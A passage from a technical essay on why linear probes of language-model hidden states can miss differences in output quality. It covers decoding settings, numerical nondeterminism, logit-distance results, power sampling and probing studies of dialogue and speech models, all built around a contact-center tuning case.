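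Models A and B share an output layer with only two tokens, "sorry" with the vector $(2,0)$ and "checking" with $(0,2)$. On one question, A's logits are 2 for "sorry" and 0 for "checking", so the probability of "sorry" is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 88%. B's logits are 0 for "sorry" and 2 for "checking".

| Input | State in A | "sorry" in A | State in B | "sorry" in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | (1, 0) | 88% | (0, 1) | 12% |
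| Statement | (−1, 0) | 12% | (0, −1) | 88% |

The two models favour different tokens on every input, and the probe scores give no hint of it. The reason is that training fits a new probe to each model, whereas the output layer stays as it is. If an invertible matrix $M$ turns A's hidden states into B's, then for any probe direction $v$ on A,

$$v^\top h = (M^{-\top}v)^\top (Mh),$$

so a probe with the direction $M^{-\top}v$ gives exactly the same scores on B. (Limited data or a penalty on large weights can make trained probes differ a little in practice.) The logits, meanwhile, change from $Wh$ to $WMh$. A probe score therefore shows that some direction separates the classes, but not how that direction lies relative to the output layer.

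### Greedy decoding hides some shifts and exaggerates others

Suppose a model gives one of two tokens a probability of 0.51, and tuning raises it to 0.90. Greedy decoding picks that token both times, so the text stays the same. If tuning instead lowers the probability to 0.49, greedy decoding switches to the other token. Yet the logit gap between the two tokens moves by 2.16 in the first case and only 0.08 in the second. Sampling with shared random numbers reflects the size of the shift better, because the original and tuned models pick different tokens in 39% of draws in the first case and 2% in the second.

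Rounding alone can cause such switches. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) ran the same models on the same prompts in two 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Between 49% and 100% of the greedy outputs differed, depending on the model and benchmark. The 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama produced different outputs on 59 of 100 maths problems. In 30 of those, the two leading tokens were exactly tied in BF16 at the step that Du and colleagues measured. On matched problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap between the two leading logits was about 5.9.

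The rounding errors that built up in the hidden states did not distinguish steps where the token flipped from other steps, so a probe would have had little to detect. Much of the disagreement arose after the last hidden state, in the multiplication by $W$. When Du and colleagues redid only that multiplication in 32-bit arithmetic, and only when the top two logits were within 0.001 of each other, the share of identical outputs rose by 22 to 36 percentage points on one type of GPU. This stopped helping at batch sizes of 8 or more, where errors from the lower layers dominated.

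Different text need not mean different quality. On a set of programming problems, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct produced the same text in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two programs either both passed or both failed the tests in 97.6% of cases. Correctness changed more often in maths, where the model's final answer went from right to wrong or the reverse on 19% of problems. Counting differing replies can therefore show a large difference between two copies of one model. The annotators' ratings in the contact-center study are better evidence, because they measure quality.

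### Small differences add up over a reply

Suppose that, given the same text so far, two models pick the same next token 99% of the time. If tokens are treated as independent, the chance that a 100-token reply comes out identical is

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37.$$

If two models choose the same next token 99.9% of the time and their disagreements are independent, about 37% of their 1,000-token replies will be identical. Real disagreements are not independent, since they cluster where two tokens are nearly tied. The 37% estimate also covers only the first disagreement. After it, the models are continuing different texts and may agree much less often.

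The effect is strong in long replies. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B across hardware configurations. Over 90% of examples diverged in BF16, often early in the text, but only 2.2% did in 32-bit arithmetic. According to the same paper, changes in GPU type, GPU count and batch size could shift the model's accuracy by up to 9% and its response length by up to 9,000 tokens.

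Small per-token differences in quality also compound over a reply. If an untuned model takes a damaging wrong turn at 1% of tokens, 63% of its 100-token replies contain at least one. Annotators who judge whole replies would notice this easily. A probe that scores individual hidden states might show a change of about one percentage point, which is about one standard error for a probe with 75% accuracy on 2,000 test items.

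### Differences the probe never reads

If training changes only the decoder of an encoder-decoder model, the encoder's hidden states for a given input stay identical, and so does the score of any probe on them, but the model's replies can change completely. The same is true of a decoder-only model if training changes only the top four layers and the probe reads the layer just below them.

Averaging hidden states over tokens can remove a difference even when the probe covers the right layer. Suppose one encoder has the hidden state $(1,0)$ at "router" and $(0,1)$ at "dropping", and another has these swapped. Both average to $(0.5, 0.5)$, so a probe on the average cannot distinguish the two encoders. A decoder can still produce different outputs for them because it attends to the tokens separately.

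Reading only the last token of the prompt can also miss differences that appear later in the reply. The final hidden state there determines the probabilities of only the first reply token. Later tokens depend on hidden states the model has not yet computed, which draw on the lower layers at every earlier position. For example, two models may both begin almost every reply with "I'm" and differ only from the fifth word onwards.

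Some evidence suggests that a short vector could summarise a prompt's effect on a much longer stretch of text. In *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2026) collected a model's logits for many combinations of prompt and continuation in a large matrix, with a row for each prompt. The matrix was close to low rank, so a fairly short vector for each prompt was enough to reconstruct its row approximately. The form of the output layer guarantees this structure only for one token ahead. The result does not imply that the short vector is the prompt's last hidden state, so a probe on that state cannot replace probes on the reply.

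### Similar outputs from dissimilar hidden states

If two models' outputs match exactly, their hidden states must be mostly alike too. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves that when two models give exactly the same next-token probabilities after every possible text, an invertible linear map connects their final hidden states, apart from any components that have no effect on the probabilities. A linear probe that uses only the part with an effect can therefore do equally well on both models.

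The two-token example has such an ineffective component, $(3,3)$. Adding it to the state $(1,0)$ gives $(4,3)$, with logits of 8 and 6. The gap is still 2, so the probability of "sorry" is still 88%. A probe could find the speaker's identity in the added component even though it doesn't affect the text. In a model with a large vocabulary, the token vectors usually point in so many directions that every component affects some probability, though the effect may be tiny.

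Real models never match exactly, and near matches guarantee much less. The usual measure of how far apart two distributions are is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

which is 0 for identical distributions and 1.52 for models A and B above. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, prove that two models can have a KL divergence as small as one likes while no linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's.

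In a two-dimensional version of their construction, the token vectors are arranged like the spokes of a wheel, and each hidden state points roughly along the spoke of its most probable token. The second model has the same spokes in a different order, and its hidden states move with them. Every input keeps its most probable token, but the runners-up change because they are the tokens on the neighbouring spokes. Lengthening all the spokes gives the top token nearly all the probability in both models, so the differences between runners-up barely affect the KL divergence. In a simulation, the KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as the spokes grew from length 3 to 18. Over the same range, a measure of linear similarity that equals 1 for hidden states related by a linear map never rose above 0.001.

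A similar rearrangement appeared in trained networks. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same image classifier twice and found "truck" between "automobile" and "ship" in one run, and between "automobile" and "horse" in the other. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but a linear similarity of only 0.55. The KL divergence between them was about 1.1, so they performed similarly without having nearly equal distributions. Their hidden states had only two dimensions, which leaves few ways to arrange ten classes.

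The KL divergence misses the rearrangement because it gives little weight to improbable tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and another gives it one in 100,000, this adds only about 0.00001 to the divergence. The log-probabilities, however, differ by 9.2. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, therefore measure the distance between the logits themselves, after centring them so that they average zero for each input:

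$$d_{\text{logit}}^2 = \mathbb{E}_x\,\lVert u(x) - u'(x)\rVert^2.$$

A small enough logit distance provably forces the two models' final hidden states to be nearly linearly related, and a linearly readable property in one model then stays approximately readable in the other. A small KL divergence gives the same guarantee only in principle. If no token has a probability below $\tau$, then $d_{\text{logit}}^2$ is at most $4(\log\tau)^2/\tau$ times the KL divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $\tau$ cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million.

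An experiment with bird images shows how much this can affect a probe's results. The researchers trained a teacher network to recognise 33 classes of bird and to make attributes such as crest colour linearly readable from its final hidden state. They then trained student networks to imitate the teacher's outputs, either by minimising KL divergence or by matching the logits.

| Network | Correct class | Attribute read by a linear probe |
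|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 0.93 | 0.06 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The KL-trained student named the birds slightly better than its teacher, but a linear probe could recover almost nothing about the birds' attributes from the student. Guessing the attribute would give about 0.03. Someone who compared the two networks by probing alone would have wrongly predicted a large gap in performance.

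It is unclear how often this happens in language models. Nielsen and colleagues tested only synthetic data and images, and their theorems cover only the last hidden state. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends results of this kind to hidden states at any layer, for a class of models that includes next-token predictors. In Nielsen and colleagues' 2025 experiments on synthetic data, wider networks learned more similar hidden states, which suggests that large models may be less prone to the problem. A tuned model should also be less prone to it than a network trained from scratch, because tuning starts from the base model's weights. The risk is probably greater when one model is a student trained to imitate the other's outputs.

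## Testing whether decoding explains the difference

A researcher can test whether the decoding strategy explains a gap in answer quality by running both models under several shared settings and seeing whether the gap changes. Nathan and colleagues did not do this, and without their settings nobody can tell how much of the improvement in ratings would remain under different decoding.

### Crossing the models with the settings

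The experiment starts with a set of prompts, such as 200 call transcripts, each with an instruction like "Summarize the dialog". Each model answers every prompt under three decoding settings, with the same prompt format and length limit. Greedy decoding, a temperature of 0.7 and full sampling at temperature 1 cover most of the usual range. With two models, this gives 1,200 replies. A colleague removes the labels and shuffles the replies so that the annotators don't know which model or setting produced each one.

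Here is an invented example of the results, with the percentage of acceptable replies in each cell:

| | Greedy | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 60 | 54 | 36 | 50 |
| Tuned model | 84 | 82 | 74 | 80 |
| **Gap** | 24 | 28 | 38 | 30 |

Each of the six scores is a sum of four parts:

$$y_{ms} = \mu + a_m + b_s + c_{ms}.$$

The overall average $\mu$ is 65. The model effect $a_m$ is −15 for the untuned model and +15 for the tuned one. The setting effect $b_s$ is +7 for greedy decoding, +3 for temperature 0.7 and −10 for temperature 1. The interaction $c_{ms}$ is the score minus these three parts. For the tuned model at temperature 1, the three parts add up to 70 and the score is 74, so the interaction is +4. It is −4 for the untuned model at the same temperature.

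In this example, decoding can't fully explain the gap, which is at least 24 points whenever both models use the same setting. But using different settings could still distort the comparison. A team that ran the untuned model at temperature 1 and the tuned one greedily would find a gap of 48 points, twice what it would find by running both greedily.

If the gap had vanished under every decoding setting the two models shared, the original difference could only have come from mismatched settings or chance. If it had vanished only under greedy decoding, the team could have fixed the untuned model's replies by switching it to greedy decoding, without any training.

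Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating a model effect. If the 1,200 replies are independent, the 30-point model effect has a standard error of about 2.6 points. The increase in the gap from 24 to 38 points has a standard error of 6.3, so it is only about 2.2 standard errors from zero. But the replies are not independent, because some calls are harder to summarize than others. To account for this, a bootstrap draws 200 prompts at random with replacement, keeps all six replies to each prompt together, recomputes the effects, and repeats the process a few thousand times.

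The size of an interaction also depends on the scale used to measure it. Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, the gap grows by 58% in percentage points but by 29% in log-odds, $\ln(p/(1-p))$, where it goes from 1.25 to 1.62. A report should therefore give the six scores as well as a test of the interaction.

### Tuned models are usually less sensitive to decoding

In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) ran such a grid on science and maths questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam benchmark. They combined two temperatures with two thresholds for nucleus sampling, where a threshold of 1 keeps every token. The table gives accuracy in percent for two pairs of Llama models, with the gaps calculated from the published scores.

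| Temperature, threshold | 70B base | 70B tuned | Gap | 8B base | 8B tuned | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.9 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 0.5 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 9.0 |
| 0.6, 1 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 3.6 | 53.5 | 61.5 | 8.0 |
| 1, 0.9 | 72.0 | 77.5 | 5.5 | 47.0 | 57.5 | 10.5 |
| 1, 1 | 63.5 | 75.9 | 12.4 | 37.0 | 50.5 | 13.5 |

For the 70B pair, the apparent effect of tuning shrinks from 12 points with full sampling at temperature 1 to nothing at the most conservative setting. The gap for the 8B pair is at least 8 points at every setting, so decoding explains much less of it. Each score has an uncertainty of roughly 2 to 5 points, which makes the smaller changes in the 8B gap hard to interpret.

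Yang and colleagues explain the pattern by how many tokens a model has to choose from. They measure this with the branching factor,

$$B = \exp\!\left(\frac{H}{N}\right),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the model's distribution over replies and $N$ is the reply's length. A model that chose evenly among five tokens at every step would have a branching factor of 5. The earlier distribution after "I'm", with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, has an entropy of 1.14 and therefore corresponds to about 3.1 equally likely tokens. Tuning typically cut the branching factor to between a half and a fifth, and at the start of a reply sometimes from about 12 to 1.2. With so few plausible tokens left, it makes little difference which rule picks among them.

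A small tuned model can be as sensitive to decoding as a large base model. Yang and colleagues report that tuned models typically lose less than 10% of their score, but the tuned 8B model lost 19.8% between the most conservative setting and full sampling, slightly more than the 70B base model's 18.6%. Within each pair, the tuned model was still steadier than the base model.

This makes the missing decoding settings a more serious gap in the contact-center study. If the annotators rated text from full sampling, part of the improvement may have come from full sampling degrading the tuned models' output less. The effect may be smaller than in the 70B pair, though, because Observe.AI started from models that already had general instruction tuning, which can produce much of the narrowing. In one series of checkpoints that Yang and colleagues examined, supervised tuning lowered the branching factor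 from 4.05 to 2.35, and later preference training only lowered it to 2.17. (In a 13-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, preference training had the larger effect.) It is unknown how much further tuning on calls would add, and decoding may affect multiple-choice accuracy differently from ratings of call summaries.

### Comparing next-token probabilities on the same text

Testing a grid of decoding settings requires many ratings, but researchers can compare the two models' next-token probabilities on the same text without any. They feed both models a prompt and a finished reply, and record each model's distribution over the next token at every position of the reply. No decoding rule runs, so any difference comes from the weights (or from rounding).

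The Jensen–Shannon divergence is a convenient measure of the difference at one position:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q).$$

Here $D$ is the KL divergence. Unlike $D$, JS has the same value whichever model comes first and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or about 0.69, even if one model gives a token zero probability. The two-token models A and B, which assigned probabilities of 88% and 12% to "sorry", have a JS divergence of 0.33.

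Whether a small divergence matters depends on the length of the reply. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two models' distributions over whole replies, then

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}\sim P}\,\big[D(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\big].$$

An average KL divergence of 0.01 per token therefore adds up to 3 over a 300-token reply, which is a large difference. The formula averages over text that the first model wrote. Since the models may differ on text that only one of them would write, it is safer to compare them on replies from both.

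*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to the base model Llama 2 7B and its chat version. The chat model generated greedy replies to 1,000 instructions, and each token was then looked up in the base model's distribution. The base model also ranked the token first at 77.7% of positions and in its top three at 92.2%. Many of the other tokens set the style of a reply, such as "Thank" or "However", or belonged to refusals and safety warnings. The two distributions grew more alike as the reply went on. Given the opening "Thank you for asking! The", a base model may continue much as the chat model would. *Nudging* (2024) found that the most probable token differs between base and tuned models more often where the base model is uncertain.

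Even when two models agree at most positions, the remaining positions can still matter. Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen2.5-32B in *Sparse but Critical* with two versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model when an automatic check found its answer correct. On solutions to problems from the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, the JS divergence was close to zero at more than 83% of positions for one version (DAPO) and more than 98% for the other (SimpleRL). They measured the divergence after nucleus-style trimming, which can hide differences among improbable tokens, but found the same pattern in estimates of the full distributions.

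They then tested how much the few divergent positions mattered. The untuned model wrote each solution, except that the program took the next token from the trained model wherever the divergence exceeded a threshold. They also ran the reverse experiment, in which the trained model wrote each solution and the untuned model supplied the tokens at the divergent positions. The table counts only replacements that changed the token.

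| Model that wrote most of the text | Source of the replacements | Tokens changed per solution | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Untuned | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Untuned | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Untuned | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Changing a few percent of the tokens added or removed nearly all the benefit of training. The untuned model's tokens were mostly plausible in context but led to worse solutions. A probe that averages over all positions, or uses only the end of the prompt, could easily miss a difference that matters at 38 positions in a long solution.

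Observe.AI, however, used supervised tuning. When Meng and colleagues tuned the same Qwen model that way, the distributions shifted at many more positions, so Observe.AI's models may differ more broadly than the two in the table. The shared-text comparison would be easy to run on them because the company already has the transcripts and the rated replies. If the distributions clearly diverged on the same text, that would show that the models differ in more than their decoding settings.

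### What decoding alone can achieve

The opposite experiment keeps the weights fixed and changes only the way the program picks text. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found that this can improve answers about as much as reinforcement learning does on some tasks. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete reply $x$ to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

$$p_\alpha(x) = \frac{p(x)^\alpha}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^\alpha}.$$

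Power sampling with $\alpha$ above 1 shifts probability towards the replies that were already more probable. This resembles low-temperature sampling, which raises next-token probabilities to the power $1/t$, but the two methods can favour different replies. Suppose the first token is either A or B. Only one reply starts with A, with probability 0.40, and three start with B, with probability 0.20 each. The table compares a temperature of 0.5 with power sampling at $\alpha = 2$, so both methods square probabilities.

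| First token | Original probability | Weight at temperature 0.5 | Probability | Weight in power sampling | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 0.40² = 0.16 | 31% | 0.40² = 0.16 | 57% |
| B | 60% | 0.60² = 0.36 | 69% | 3 × 0.20² = 0.12 | 43% |

Low temperature squares the combined probability of the three B replies, which makes A even less likely. Power sampling squares each reply's probability separately, so it favours A, which leads to the single most probable reply. Karan and Du argue that this helps with reasoning, where a first step may look promising but lead to many continuations that are all weak.

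Nobody can compute the sum in the denominator for real text, because it covers every possible reply. Karan and Du avoid it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two replies' probabilities:

1. Generate a block of 192 tokens at a temperature of 0.25.
2. Pick a random position in the text so far and generate a new version of everything from that position on.
3. Keep the new text $x'$ or return to the old text $x$, according to the probability below.
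4. After ten such attempts, add another block and repeat, up to 3,072 tokens.

The program accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{p(x')^\alpha\, q(x\,|\,x')}{p(x)^\alpha\, q(x'\,|\,x)}\right\},$$

where $q(x'\,|\,x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ when the current text is $x$. In the A and B example, suppose that each proposal is a fresh reply sampled from the original model. With $\alpha = 2$, the fraction then reduces to $p(x')/p(x)$. A move from a B reply to the A reply always succeeds, since 0.40/0.20 is above 1, and a move in the other direction succeeds half the time. In the long run the two flows must balance. If $s$ is the share of time spent on A, then $s \times 0.6 \times 0.5 = (1-s) \times 0.4$, which gives $s = 57\%$, the same as in the table.

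Karan and Du tested the method with $\alpha = 4$ on three models and compared it with versions of the same models trained on maths problems using GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The scores below are the percentages of correct answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming tasks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, maths | Code | Qwen2.5-7B, maths | Code | Phi-3.5-mini, maths | Code |
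|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 49.6 | 32.9 | 49.8 | 32.9 | 40.0 | 21.3 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 47.8 | 58.5 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 70.6 | 62.2 | 50.8 | 73.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 74.0 | 56.1 | 40.6 | 13.4 |

On maths, reinforcement learning raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 28.9 points. Without any training, power sampling raised it by 25.2 points and lowering the temperature raised it by 19.4. Standard decoding was therefore a weak baseline, and anyone who used it for the untuned model would have attributed to training an improvement that they could mostly have got by changing a decoding setting. The Phi results are a less demanding test, because reinforcement learning barely helped that model on maths and made it worse at code.

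Karan and Du estimate that power sampling generates 8.84 times as many tokens as ordinary decoding on MATH500. It helped less on AlpacaEval 2.0, whose 805 requests for general help are closer to customer service than maths is. In this benchmark, an automatic judge compares each reply with one from GPT-4 Turbo. Qwen2.5-7B's win rate, adjusted for length, rose from 7.05% to 8.59% with power sampling and fell to 5.29% at low temperature. Phi's win rate was slightly higher at low temperature (18.15%) than with power sampling (17.65%).

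Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, made the method faster by working out the next-token probabilities that it implies:

$$p_\alpha(x_t \,|\, x_{<t}) \;\propto\; p(x_t \,|\, x_{<t})^\alpha\, \zeta(x_t), \qquad \zeta(x_t) = \sum_{x_{>t}} p(x_{>t} \,|\, x_{\le t})^\alpha.$$

The first factor is low-temperature sampling. The correction $\zeta$ is larger when a token leads to a few probable continuations than when the probability is spread over many. In the example, A has one continuation with probability 1, so $\zeta = 1$. B has three continuations with probability 1/3 each, so $\zeta = 3 \times (1/3)^2 = 1/3$. Multiplying B's low-temperature weight of 0.36 by 1/3 gives 0.12, B's weight under power sampling.

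Their program estimates $\zeta$ from eight trial continuations for each of the eight most probable candidates, and corrects for the bias that so few trials cause. It looks ahead in blocks to save time. This cut the average time per problem from 2.5 to 0.22 minutes on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and from 0.63 to 0.25 minutes in the case with the smallest saving. Accuracy was at least as good as with the slower algorithm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.8% on maths and 75.6% on code.

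Ji and colleagues also tested DeepSeek-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning, using the same samplers. The table shows accuracy on MATH500 and on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions.

| Sampler | Untuned, maths | Trained, maths | Gap | Untuned, science | Trained, science | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard decoding | 36.2 | 49.2 | 13.0 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 0.0 |
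| Low temperature | 36.6 | 41.2 | 4.6 | 43.0 | 30.3 | −12.7 |
| Power sampling, slower version | 42.4 | 49.4 | 7.0 | 34.5 | 34.9 | 0.4 |
| Power sampling, faster version | 46.4 | 50.2 | 3.8 | 36.4 | 36.4 | 0.0 |

The maths gap between the untuned and trained models shrinks both with the faster version of power sampling and at low temperature, but for different reasons. Power sampling improves the untuned model by 10.2 points and the trained one by only 1.0. Low temperature leaves the untuned model almost unchanged and lowers the trained one's score by 8 points. Reporting only the gap would therefore not show which model had changed. In science, the untuned model scores 12.7 points higher than the trained one at low temperature. With 198 questions, that difference has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is probably not due to chance.

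Closing a gap in accuracy also doesn't make two models alike. On 100 maths problems with eight attempts each, Ji and colleagues found duplicate answers in 83.3% of cases after reinforcement learning but in 62.5% with power sampling, so training narrowed the range of answers much more than the sampler did.

Power sampling shows that a change in decoding can greatly improve answers while leaving probe scores equal, as in the contact-center puzzle. It keeps the weights the same, so any probe on fixed text gets exactly the same score before and after the change, but the maths accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B rises by 25 points. Observe.AI changed the weights, though, so power sampling cannot show what caused its improvement. Power sampling also favours replies that already have a high probability, which often works in maths. But if an untuned model gives little probability to the kind of call summary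 that Observe.AI's annotators liked, sharpening its distribution would make such summaries even rarer.

### When hidden states contain more than the text shows

Even a good decoding strategy may fail to bring out information that a probe can find. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this by scoring answers from inside and outside the model with one measure. For each question they collected correct and incorrect answers, and calculated the share of correct–incorrect pairs in which the correct answer got the higher score:

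$$K = \frac{\text{pairs with the correct answer scored higher}}{\text{all correct–incorrect pairs}}.$$

The "external" scores use only the model's token probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer, another adjusts that probability for length, and a third is the probability that the model outputs "True" when a prompt asks whether the answer is correct. The "internal" score comes from a linear probe on the model's hidden states for the question and answer together. Gekhman and colleagues say that the model has hidden knowledge if the internal score ranks answers better than every external score.

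One question asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares part of its name with a BMW engine. For Gemma 2 9B, two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", were each compared with four incorrect ones, making eight pairs. The probability of generating each answer ranked three pairs correctly, or two after adjusting for length. The "True" score ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly. The model gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01, so ordinary sampling would nearly always produce a wrong answer.

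The full study used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and three instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. For each question, each model generated one greedy answer and 1,000 samples at temperature 1. A language model judged which answers were correct, and the team added the correct answer from the dataset if the model had not generated it. In relative terms, $K$ was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best external score, ranging from 14% higher for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

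In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one although the model had not produced it once in 1,000 samples. The share was 7.2% under a stricter count, which excluded questions where any correct wording had come up and required the dataset's answer to have a probability below 0.01. Luck may account for some of these cases, since a random ranking would put one correct answer above 20 incorrect ones about 5% of the time. The probe also had an advantage over the external scores because only the probe was trained on labelled examples, which came from a separate set of about 2,000 questions. Some of the gap between the probe and the external scores may therefore reflect this training rather than information that the model fails to express.

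Greedy decoding answered 21.2% of the questions correctly. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%, and adding the missing correct answers to the list raised it to 32.0%. Lowering the temperature or trimming improbable tokens would not have supplied those answers, because both make rare tokens rarer. The answers were missing because the trained weights gave them too little probability.

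This suggests another way two models could have equal probe scores but give answers of different quality. An untuned contact-center model's hidden states might already distinguish good replies from bad ones, and tuning might mainly make the good ones more probable. Gekhman and colleagues did not compare models before and after tuning, and short facts are much easier to grade than call summaries, so their study cannot show that this happened at Observe.AI.

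Their measure could test this, however. Annotators would assemble good and bad replies to the same calls, and the researcher would calculate $K$ for both models, once from the replies' probabilities and once from a probe. Suppose $K$ from the probe was 0.85 for both models, while $K$ from the probabilities rose from 0.60 before tuning to 0.80 after. Tuning would then have improved the ranking of replies by probability without making good replies easier to distinguish from bad ones with the probe. If $K$ from the probe also rose, the original null result would more likely reflect which properties and hidden states the nine probing tasks covered.

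## Reading conversational structure from hidden states

The nine contact-center tasks cover only part of the conversational structure that researchers have looked for in hidden states. Other studies have tried to identify the topic of a conversation, the moment when a speaker is about to stop, the function of an "uh-huh" and the character a chatbot is playing. Only some used linear probes, and the rest used small neural networks, clustering or nearest-neighbour search. The choice of method can affect whether researchers find a structure at all.

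### Early dialogue models

Before 2020, researchers judged chatbots mainly by the text they produced. In *Probing Neural Dialog Models for Conversational Understanding*, Saleh, Deutsch and colleagues (2020) instead probed the encoders of six dialogue models. Three had about 14 million parameters and were trained only on DailyDialog, a set of conversations from a website for English learners. The other three had about 70 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia before DailyDialog. Each size included a transformer and two recurrent networks, one with attention and one without. Recurrent networks process text one token at a time.

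The eight probing tasks included the type of answer a question calls for, whether two turns contradict each other, the user's intent, the sentiment of a turn and the topic of the conversation. The probe was a two-layer neural network, so it wasn't linear. Saleh and colleagues trained it on the encoder's output and, for comparison, on averaged word embeddings, which carry no information about the order of words within a turn. They then repeated the experiment with models that had trained on dialogues whose turns were in random order. The table gives the average accuracy in percent over the eight tasks. (The averages are recalculated, because the published ones for the small recurrent network are 4 to 5 points lower than its task scores imply.)

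| Model | Word embeddings | Encoder output | Encoder output, shuffled training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small recurrent | 70.5 | 64.4 | 63.6 |
| Small recurrent with attention | 69.7 | 67.8 | 67.9 |
| Small transformer | 74.7 | 60.7 | 58.9 |
| Large recurrent | 73.8 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| Large recurrent with attention | 74.0 | 74.0 | 73.4 |
| Large transformer | 74.3 | 65.0 | 63.8 |

The encoder's output did not score clearly higher than its input word embeddings in any of the six models. Saleh and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that the encoder emphasizes information that helps produce the next reply and loses other information that the probing tasks require.

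Shuffling the training dialogues lowered the average score by less than two points, and Saleh and colleagues concluded that the models made little use of turn order. But the average hides two opposite changes. In all six models, the sentiment score fell by 2.5 to 6.8 points, while the topic score stayed the same or rose by up to 8.4 points. This makes some sense, since a conversation's topic hardly depends on the order of its turns, while a turn's sentiment may depend on the turn before it. Both datasets are small, so this is only a hint that the models learned something from turn order.

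Saleh and colleagues also anticipated the contact-center puzzle, warning that a model could do well on probes of its hidden states and still write badly because of a weakness in its decoder.

### Turn-taking between two speech models

Moshi is a speech model that can listen and speak at the same time, so it has to determine when to start and stop talking. In *Synchronization and Turn-Taking in Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Riera, Brusco and colleagues (2026) connected two copies of Moshi and fed each copy's audio tokens into the other. One copy played a customer seeking a medical appointment and the other played the agent. The team varied the line noise, the model version (default or tuned) and a decoding setting that discourages silence. This produced 2,880 conversations of 100 seconds each, or 80 hours of audio.

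At each time step, Riera and colleagues saved the hidden state from the last layer of Moshi's main transformer. They trained probes to predict when a stretch of speech ends and whether the same speaker then continues or the other takes over. The probes were LSTMs, recurrent networks with a running memory, so each prediction could draw on all earlier hidden states as well as the latest. To test how early signs of these events appear, they withheld up to 1.92 seconds of the most recent states.

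The probes predicted both events better than chance from either the speaker's or the listener's hidden states, even at the longest delays. Riera and colleagues call the long-delay results optimistic. All the conversations were short and began from the same prompt, so a probe could have learned their usual timing. A recurrent probe could do this especially easily because it can track elapsed time.

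Tuning made little difference to predictions of the end of speech and almost none to predictions of a change of speaker. This resembles the contact-center result, but each probe had only 32 conversations for training and 8 for testing, so it could have missed a modest effect. Riera and colleagues did find a difference when they compared the two copies' hidden states using CKA, a 0-to-1 measure of how similar two sets of states are in their internal geometry. Peak similarity was lower when both copies were the default version than when at least one was tuned, perhaps because the tuned model had trained on conversations about similar topics. Since the copies generated their own conversations, the difference could also come from what they said.

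Riera and colleagues also changed the decoding by subtracting a constant from the logit of the silence token, which Moshi emits while it is not speaking. If the probability of silence at some step is 0.90, subtracting 2 from the logit divides the odds of 9 to 1 by $e^2$, or about 7.4, which lowers the probability to 0.55.

The bias against silence, like any decoding setting, can affect the hidden states only through the tokens it selects. Both copies receive those tokens, so if one copy speaks where it would otherwise have stayed silent, the later hidden states of both change. Riera and colleagues found that the similarity between the copies' states fell as the bias grew, although the weights stayed the same. Anyone comparing two models on their own text needs to use the same decoding settings for both, because different settings alone may make the hidden states differ.

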